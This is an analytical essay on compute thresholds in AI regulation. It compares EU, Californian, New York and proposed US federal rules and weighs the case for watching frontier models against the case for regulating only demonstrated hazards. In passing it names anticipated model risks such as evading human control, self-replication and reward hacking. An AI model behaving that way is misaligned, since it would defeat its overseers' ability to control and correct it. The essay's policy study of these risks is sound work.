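# The frontier-novelty rationale for training-compute triggers in AI regulation

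## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to decide which AI developers owe special duties to the public. For example, a developer whose model passes a stated number of operations must test it for dangerous abilities or report accidents to a regulator. Such a rule is a compute trigger, and the number is its compute line. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted compute triggers, and members of the US Congress have proposed more.

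Lawmakers aim these rules at frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. That group changes with every major release. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven such models in May 2026, each from a different company. A list like this goes out of date within months, so a statute needs a more stable test, and training compute provides one. As a result, the legal term differs from the ordinary one. California law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a model keeps that status no matter how far later models surpass it.

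### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips mostly use. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second.

For a language model the total follows from two quantities. The first is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Hence the usual estimate:

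training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's 10^26. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters are included in the formula.

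An estimate can also start from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 20,000 A100s would need ten weeks to match Llama's total. In practice they would need longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They think it matters more which stages of training are counted, and they would count only pre-training, the first large run on text. Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Companies also fine-tune models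 so often that measuring again each time would be impractical. Yet Heim and Koessler accept that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Legislators have mostly chosen to count all the compute that goes into a model. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the original run. The gap between total compute and the original run's compute has grown since 2024, as developers have moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, and it affects how well any compute threshold still tracks capability.

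### Why legislators chose compute

The scientific case rests on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, the average error in its predictions. Researchers usually fit a curve of the form L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller runs. If data and parameters grow in step, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by the same proportion. The curve is smooth enough for a developer to forecast a large model's loss before building it. A model's practical abilities follow compute less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes abilities that generally improve with compute but occasionally leap in surprising ways, but it still treats compute as a reasonable guide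 to base capabilities.

The practical argument for a compute trigger is that a regulator can have the estimate before the model exists, because the developer settles the number of parameters and tokens in advance. Tests of dangerous capabilities have to wait until there is a model, and user counts until there is a product on the market. Heim and Koessler concede that measured capabilities and formal risk estimates would track risk better than compute does. They prefer compute as an initial filter because it is cheap to calculate and because outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning a developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so most universities and small firms stay below the threshold.

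None of this determines a specific compute threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds now in law. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 operations as a threshold, no model on the market had reached it.

### The triggers in law and in Congress

That first use came in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. By Maldonado's account, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, so no released model had crossed the order's threshold while it was in force.

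The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold based on their capabilities. The lower threshold covers many more models. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, while only a handful had passed 10^26.

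In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that also used compute to define its scope, and convened a working group on frontier models. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, puts that group's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with both a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, and Illinois adopted matching terms in SB 315. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)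 compared them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus whose common element is a duty to adopt and publish a safety framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks.

Federal drafters at first used the same threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill in October 2025 that covered any model above 10^26 operations. The draft Great American AI Act of 2026 did the same, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it added a revenue test for every frontier developer, while the states apply one only to large developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then put 10^26 into the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

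By December 2026, attention had moved to three newer texts: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline on 19 November, and the announcement mentions no compute number (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues give no compute threshold for any of the three, and Trahan's revision may not have kept the July number.

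| Measure | Compute line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Notify the government of training; report on the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters); share results of adversarial tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | Adopted June 2024; in force | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
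| California SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Signed September 2025; in force | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, on California's terms | Enacted; amended March 2026 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26, on California's terms | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports |
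| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26, plus revenue and spending tiers | Introduced July 2026; sent to committee | Transparency and incident reports; for larger developers, audits and independent verification |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No figure given | Proposed | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | No figure given | Discussion draft | Safety frameworks; incident reports; government evaluators inside companies; federal safety standards |
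| MONITOR Act | No figure given | Introduced December 2026 | Government approval before release |

The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definition still fits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The October 2025 bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a joint resolution of Congress. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would help if it covered too many harmless models, but not if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with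 less compute, which is the main reason Heim and Koessler give for lowering a threshold over time.

### A filter or a verdict

A regulator can use a compute threshold as a filter, to decide where to look, or as a verdict, to decide what a developer may do. The duties in the table divide roughly the same way into information duties, which require a developer to notify, test, document, report or give access, and restrictive duties, which require it to delay, change or withhold a model.

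Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds almost entirely as filters. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and calls for a way to update the threshold.

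The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how a legislature can use training compute to determine which models a regulator may act on, without using it to decide whether to suspend them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. None of these requirements stops a model. To suspend one, the Secretary of Commerce needs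 a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it lasts only 45 days. If the developer contests the order, the Secretary has to justify it.

Other measures come closer to a judgment about the model itself. The EU's list consists largely of information duties, but the duty to mitigate systemic risks can require changes to the model. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, because every model within its scope would have to wait for approval. If a compute threshold defined that scope, crossing it would be enough to delay a model's release, even if the model later proved harmless.

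The distinction matters because compute is a rough measure, and its errors do more harm in a verdict than in a filter. A filter that catches a harmless model makes the developer pay for some tests and paperwork, while a verdict deprives the public of the model, perhaps for months. An argument good enough to justify a reporting duty may therefore be too weak to justify a ban.

Advocates of compute triggers make two arguments, often together. The hazard-proxy rationale is that more compute means more of a known danger, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The frontier-novelty rationale is that compute identifies the models most likely to do what no earlier model could, and that unknown risks, for which no tests exist yet, would appear first in those models. The question is whether the frontier-novelty rationale can justify a compute trigger on the evidence available in December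 2026, and if so, for which duties.

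## The case for watching the most advanced models because their risks are unknown

In July 2023, a few months before President Biden signed his executive order, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed a scheme for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they wanted, such as a risk assessment before training, have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. They also believed that no model then in use had abilities that dangerous, so they based their case on the next generation of models, which they thought regulators should assume might be dangerous.

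They acknowledge that their definition has a practical drawback, because a regulator has to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply. Some of them therefore preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing novel and broad capabilities. Under this approach, which is the purest form of the frontier-novelty rationale, a law could cover any model that uses more training compute than those already deployed, without anyone first judging the model's dangers.

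Toner and Fist drew a similar distinction in *Regulating the AI Frontier* in October 2023, after a series of workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups. They noted that people used "frontier AI" both for models that "push into the unknown" and for any model above a certain level of riskiness. As the field advances, older models drop out of the first group but stay in the second, which keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought regulation should target the first group, because nobody could say how general-purpose AI would develop and governments needed more information about it.

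### The argument in five steps

Defenders of this view do not set it out as a formal argument, and most of them combine it with the claim that compute tracks known risks. Taken by itself, it has five premises:

1. A model more capable than any before it may have dangerous abilities that no existing model has.
2. Nobody can reliably foresee which abilities these will be or when they will appear.
3. The models trained with the most compute are likely to show them first.
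4. A regulator can know a model's training compute before anyone can test the model.
5. The duties that a compute trigger imposes mainly produce information.

If all five hold, a government can reasonably place these duties on the developer of a very large model before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

Three of the five premises are empirical claims that experience could refute: new dangers may appear, nobody can foresee them, and the largest training runs will show them first. The premise that compute is known early is also factual, but it concerns measurement rather than AI's dangers. The fifth premise, about what the duties consist of, is a matter of policy because legislators decide what a trigger requires. A law that made developers withhold their models would not satisfy it, even if the other four were true.

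The conclusion also depends on the value judgment that early warning of a severe danger is worth a modest but certain burden, even if most searches find nothing. Samuel Hammond makes a similar judgment openly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to require disclosures from AI companies. Hammond argues that even someone who doubts that superhuman AI is near can find this prudent, because of the "option value" it provides under "fundamental uncertainty". In other words, a government that already collects information can act sooner if the danger proves real and can stop collecting it if not.

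### Why new dangers are hard to foresee

Anderljung and colleagues call the difficulty of foreseeing dangerous abilities the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but they cite skills that improved suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers attribute these jumps to how the tests were scored. Even if those researchers are right, a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test.

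A model's abilities also keep changing after its release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users found they could get much better answers by asking a model to reason step by step. Developers can add further abilities by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to a search engine or a calculator. Faults can also go unnoticed for years after release, as when a user discovered that one odd string of characters made OpenAI's language model GPT-3 malfunction. A clean test result before release is therefore provisional, because it reflects only what the model can do with the methods known at the time.

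The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares AI with aviation to explain why numerical limits on risk are hard to apply to frontier models (*Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. For frontier AI there is little historical data, and models may fail in unprecedented ways. The comparison supports the premise that nobody can yet calculate the risks of a new model in advance, though it does not show that compute is the right substitute for numerical risk limits.

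A risk can be unknown because nobody knows when models will become capable of a danger people can already name, or because nobody has thought of the danger at all. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, discusses the first kind. It calls these risks "anticipated" because they depend on abilities that models lack today but may develop soon. Its examples include giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks and self-replication. Anderljung and colleagues give a similar list that adds highly persuasive disinformation and the evasion of human control. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* goes further, saying that crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a model is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, "and especially unknown dangerous capabilities".

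The difference affects which duties make sense. A regulator can require a test for help with biological weapons years before any model passes it. It cannot require a test for a danger nobody has imagined, so it has to depend on open-ended probing by outside experts, accident reports, and employees who are free to speak up. The published defences are therefore most detailed about dangers that have already been identified but whose timing is uncertain, and offer less on the dangers that would be most novel.

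### Why the largest training runs come first

Transformer based its case for watching the largest models partly on past experience. Up to late 2024, the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning to train still larger ones. Hammond predicts that the most dangerous models will be expensive to train, so only large companies will be able to build them, "at least initially". Toner and Fist expect novel capabilities to emerge first in models that need enormous amounts of computation, if AI development continues along the lines of recent years.

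All three claims are about the order in which models acquire an ability, and none implies that the ability will stay expensive. Hammond calls it pointless to restrict capabilities that are widely available or cheap to train from scratch.

Heim and Koessler turn the idea of a frontier into a scheme for placing the threshold. They divide models into three bands, using figures from mid-2024:

| Band | Training compute | What a threshold at this level achieves | Main drawback |
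|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Concentrates on the few models most likely to be risky | May miss dangerous models below it |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | Lets governments verify developers' claims that current models are safe | Covers models that developers have already tested |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Leaves a wide margin of safety | Burdens many developers whose models prove harmless |

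Heim and Koessler consider models above the frontier the most important to include at any time, because these models "may have unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities". Watching them would help a government identify problems early and see what other developers will soon be able to build. Heim and Koessler do not rely on this frontier-novelty rationale alone. They also call the correlation between compute and risk the most important feature of training compute, and perhaps the most controversial.

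Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its capabilities, which in turn correlate with its risks. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A threshold meant to mark a known danger depends on the whole chain, and on knowing roughly how much compute produces how much danger. Finding new dangers requires only that the models with the most compute tend to reach new abilities first. A regulator can use that pattern without knowing whether 10^26 operations produce a dangerous model or a harmless one.

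Ranking models by compute can still give the wrong order of risk. Anderljung and colleagues describe how a model trained with less compute and data may be riskier than one trained with more, if its developer has found a better algorithm or dataset. Sara Hooker, one of their co-authors, later questioned whether compute was a usable guide to risk at all.

### Why the timing matters

The threshold has to apply early because models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let selected researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. They add that someone can steal a model before its developer releases it. If a government starts examining a model only after release, it may discover a dangerous ability too late for anyone to withdraw the model. Since developers plan their compute in advance,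 a compute trigger can apply during training, while the developer can still improve security or prepare tests.

Early knowledge of an ability is useful even if nobody can stop it from spreading. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that as methods improve, more developers can eventually build what only a few could build at first. On this view, watching the most advanced models gives researchers and governments months to understand a new ability and, if necessary, prepare defences before models with that ability become common.

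Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. In both cases, regulators use a simple number to decide where to look. The contaminant test is a poor precedent for the frontier-novelty rationale, though, because the agency already knows that the substance can do harm. The platform rule is closer, because it uses size to decide who must search for risks, whatever those turn out to be.

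### Why the duties should produce information

Toner and Fist favoured a register of large models as a first step. Developers would tell the regulator how much compute a model required, what data and architecture they used, how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how they managed risks and security. The regulator would decide which of these details to publish. They thought it was too early to prescribe particular tests or security practices, or to require a licence for training, because good practice was still immature, agencies had little expertise, and heavy burdens would tempt developers to design models to avoid the threshold.

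Transformer proposes that every model above the threshold be tested for dangerous capabilities, and that the government impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. The essay argues that without the threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such danger. Large companies could afford this, but many startups could not. This is a persuasive argument against universal testing but a weaker one against other ways of choosing which models to test. Transformer dismisses those more briefly, on the ground that user numbers, spending and demonstrated impact are less closely related to performance than compute is, and that some of them are unavailable until a model is in use.

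Heim and Koessler's general principle is that the cruder a measure is as a guide to risk, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. Hammond shows similar restraint in his theses, supporting the use of compute to select the leading laboratories for safety testing and disclosure "as a temporary measure" while calling most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature.

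Anderljung and colleagues discuss measures beyond gathering information, including licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. When tests find no severe risk but leave considerable uncertainty, they suggest restricting the transfer of the model's weights to high-risk parties and monitoring the model closely, perhaps for 12 months, before declaring it free of severe risk. The limit on transfers is a restrictive duty that would rest on uncertainty alone, and the five premises do not justify it. It needs a further argument that waiting would do less harm than it might prevent.

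### Two thresholds that move in opposite directions

Both rationales could lead a legislature to choose the same compute threshold on the day it passes a law, but they would justify different thresholds as technology changes. Suppose a hazardous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a dangerous virus, first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run to date. Assume, for illustration, that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, while the largest training run grows by a factor of four.

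A threshold meant to catch every model with the known hazard has to follow the falling cost of producing it. After t years it should be:

hazard threshold = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

After two years, this gives 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold meant to catch only models at the new frontier has to follow the largest training run:

novelty threshold = 10^26 × 4^t

After two years this gives 10^26 × 16, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The gap between the two thresholds widens twelvefold every year.

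| Years after the law passes | Threshold for the known hazard | Threshold for the new frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 144 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1,728 |

No fixed compute threshold can serve both purposes for long. If a legislature leaves it at 10^26 FLOP, by the second year the law misses models trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP that could have the original hazard. It also covers models trained with only one-sixteenth of the compute of the largest run, which are unlikely to be the first to show a new capability.

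Whether each threshold rises or falls depends on further assumptions. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods determine only how fast a hazard threshold might have to fall. If AI helps defenders repair software faster than it helps attackers break into it, a given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could stay where it is or rise. A novelty threshold rises only as long as training runs keep growing. If they stopped growing, it would stay the same while the hazard threshold continued to fall.

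There are also two ways to make a novelty threshold rise. The simpler one is a frontier-relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, which rises automatically as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler mention this option but would still let regulators adjust the result. The other way is to raise the threshold when tests find nothing dangerous. Transformer suggested setting it between the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and the expected compute of its successor, GPT-5. If models at the GPT-5 level showed nothing dangerous, the government could raise it again. The threshold would stop rising if a test found a danger, whereas a frontier-relative threshold would keep rising and no longer cover the dangerous models.

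In one appendix, Anderljung and colleagues set out an option suited to a known hazard and another suited to the search for new ones. The first is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would fall according to a formula based on how well new models perform on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law are adjusted for inflation. The second would regulate only models expected to outperform the most capable ones already shown to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues recommend neither option and do not describe any of their definitions as fully satisfying.

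One rationale can also give way to the other. Anderljung and colleagues expect that once tests at the frontier have found a dangerous ability, regulators could identify the training runs likely to reproduce it, even runs well short of the state of the art. A government looking for new dangers might therefore need one rule that moves up with the frontier, and separate rules for each danger it has found. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed on a similar approach, with several types of threshold that serve different purposes and use different metrics, so that the measure used to select a model for scrutiny could differ from the one used to decide on its release.

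### How the EU and US texts combine the two rationales

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without mentioning harm. Heim and Koessler take this to mean whichever models are most advanced at the time. They argue that if the legislators had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, they would have named the date for the sake of legal certainty. On that reading, the definition fits the frontier-novelty rationale, and the Commission would have to adjust the compute threshold as the frontier moves.

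Article 51 is harder to classify. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", which would raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. But its first example of a reason to amend them is algorithmic improvement, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the aim is to keep covering that capability, the compute threshold should fall. Article 51 also mentions more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler suspect this is a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation changes who can afford a model but not the capability obtained from each operation.

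Recital 111 of the EU AI Act explains that the law singles out certain models because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (European Commission, *Recital 111*). This is close to the hazard-proxy rationale, with capability as the link between compute and danger. At its end, the recital says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities (Future of Life Institute text). But the recital also fits the search for unknown risks, since the legislators accepted that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*).

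The Act therefore defines the models it targets by their novelty, explains that choice partly by their hazards, and identifies them with a compute threshold that can serve either purpose only for a time. In mid-2024 the threshold did mark the frontier, as Heim and Koessler counted only a handful of models that had probably passed 10^25 FLOP. A year later at least 30 had. The July 2026 amendment to the Act mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and reduces paperwork for smaller firms (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The threshold is still 10^25, so the Act covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Covering them is easier to defend as a precaution against known hazards than as a search for new ones.

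President Biden's 2023 order combined the rationales differently. Its wording, as quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, focused on hazards from models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. But its general threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. No known model had reached it, so no one had observed a model of that size doing any of these things. The threshold makes most sense as a way to watch for the next generation of models, and the order's reporting duties suited that purpose.

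The same order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold followed the hazard-proxy rationale much more clearly. The government had a specific danger in mind and lowered the number because specialised biological models need far less compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because researchers had established few scaling laws for biological tools. Those tools also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so the threshold could have covered many laboratories.

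The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update both numbers regularly but did not say whether to raise or lower them. By contrast, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act allows its threshold only to rise, which is consistent with a search for new dangers at the frontier.

### What crossing the threshold means

The frontier-novelty rationale allows that a model above the threshold may be harmless. Anderljung and colleagues expect any workable definition to cover some harmless models, and Transformer accepts that many large models may pose none of the risks it describes. The wording of the EU's AI Act can obscure this, because it classifies the models it covers as posing "systemic risk". Under the frontier-novelty rationale, that label would mean only that a model is advanced enough for its risks to be uncertain. The Act's rebuttal procedure is compatible with that meaning, because it also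 depends on a comparison with the most advanced models.

The rationale also does not imply that a model below the threshold is safe. Researchers changed the objective of MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the model found tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues leave such narrow models out of their proposal because people who build a tool to find poisons generally know what they are building, so legislators can write rules that target that use, and courts can more easily hold the builders liable. The developer of a large general-purpose model, by contrast, may produce a dangerous ability without intending or noticing it.

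A clean test result does not refute the rationale either, because its defenders treat it as a reason to raise the threshold and examine the next generation. The duties therefore have no obvious end, since each larger generation will have abilities nobody has measured, and a government could use that to justify another round of testing. Hammond describes the trigger as temporary but names no condition for ending it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* allows for abolishing a threshold once adequate protective measures exist or models of that size have proved safe. Models larger than any yet built cannot have been proved safe, so ending the threshold for them would depend on protective measures that work against dangers nobody has yet identified.

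## The case for regulating only hazards that have been shown

Critics of compute triggers object mainly to duties imposed without a specified danger or an end date. They want legislators to regulate only hazards that an incident, an experiment or a measured capability has already shown. Most of their case dates from 2024, when the EU had just adopted its threshold and California was debating SB 1047. They make four independent arguments: the thresholds lack evidence, harm depends on how people use a model, a model should be judged only by what it adds to existing dangers, and rules about unknown risks divert attention from known ones.

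### Thresholds that no model had reached

The argument from evidence comes from *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere at the time. She divides governing risk into two tasks: working out how large a risk is and where it comes from, and choosing a proportionate response. Medieval Europe failed at the first task during the plague because nobody knew that rats carried the disease. In 1666, London's authorities knew the danger of fire well but hesitated to act, which was a failure at the second task.

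Hooker thinks known harms do not justify the compute thresholds that governments have chosen. In July 2024 no deployed model had reached the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, and only a handful would have come under the EU's rule. Researchers had found that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and that they memorise more of their training data, which can then leak. But these harms appear in models far below either threshold, so they cannot explain why governments set the thresholds so high. Hooker infers that the thresholds rest on a belief that future amounts of compute will bring new, unforeseen risks, and she calls them precautionary policy.

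She then argues that nobody can place such a threshold well. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. If the threshold is too low, regulators have too many models to examine, and if it is too high, the rule has no practical effect. Hooker also wants governments to state which future risks they have in mind, because otherwise the public cannot judge whether the rule is likely to reduce them. This demand is harder to answer than her complaint about the numbers, which would apply to any threshold because all are somewhat arbitrary.

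Defenders of compute triggers accept both of Hooker's facts and treat them as reasons for the rule. Both readings are coherent because they assume different purposes for the threshold. If a threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to identify dangerous models, it has no evidence behind it if no model that large exists, and no basis for its number if nobody can predict abilities from compute. But a threshold meant to select models for testing belongs just above existing models, because nobody has tested the next generation. Poor predictions strengthen the case for testing, since a regulator who could already foresee a model's abilities would learn little from a test.

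*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer by the AI developer Cohere that draws on Hooker's essay, confuses the frontier-novelty rationale with the hazard-proxy rationale. It quotes the European Commission's frontier-novelty explanation that the capabilities of models above the threshold are "not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. It then restates this as the claim that compute is a proxy for capability, which in turn indicates risk, and responds to that claim instead. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the limits doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for obstacles near airports. In those cases the link between the measure and the harm is well established, but nobody could establish such a link for a danger that has not yet appeared.

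Hooker also challenges the premise that the largest training runs will show new dangers first. She believes that small models are rapidly becoming more capable and riskier. If she is right, this weakens the case even for a threshold that only selects models for testing.

One of her facts is now out of date, because researchers have been able to study models above the US threshold since the release of Grok 3. But the same problem recurs with each larger generation of models.

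### Harm that depends on how people use a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether regulators should focus on models at all. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may be ordinary, such as a reminder that a task is due. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails, including legitimate ones. Email scanners and lists of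 malicious web addresses work better because they operate where the attack arrives.

They make the same argument about biological weapons. Information on making pathogens is already online, and the harder steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker might ask a model concern ordinary biology. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, used similar reasoning in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly to call for federal rules on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. They also pointed out that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model online.

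If safety depends this much on context, a compute trigger is based on the wrong measure. A regulator cannot tell from the number of operations used in training whether a model will write marketing emails or fraudulent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse. They say it is weaker for accidents and for reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. They also exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that policymakers have to decide case by case, because some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system.

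A more basic difficulty is that defenders need to know what they are defending against. Email scanners work well because engineers have had decades of phishing to learn from. Nobody yet knows where to place defences against a new kind of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this in their recommendations on red teaming, in which experts try to misuse a system to find its weaknesses. They want red teams to give early warning of what the most advanced models allow attackers to do, such as automating a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. Society could then prepare its defences.

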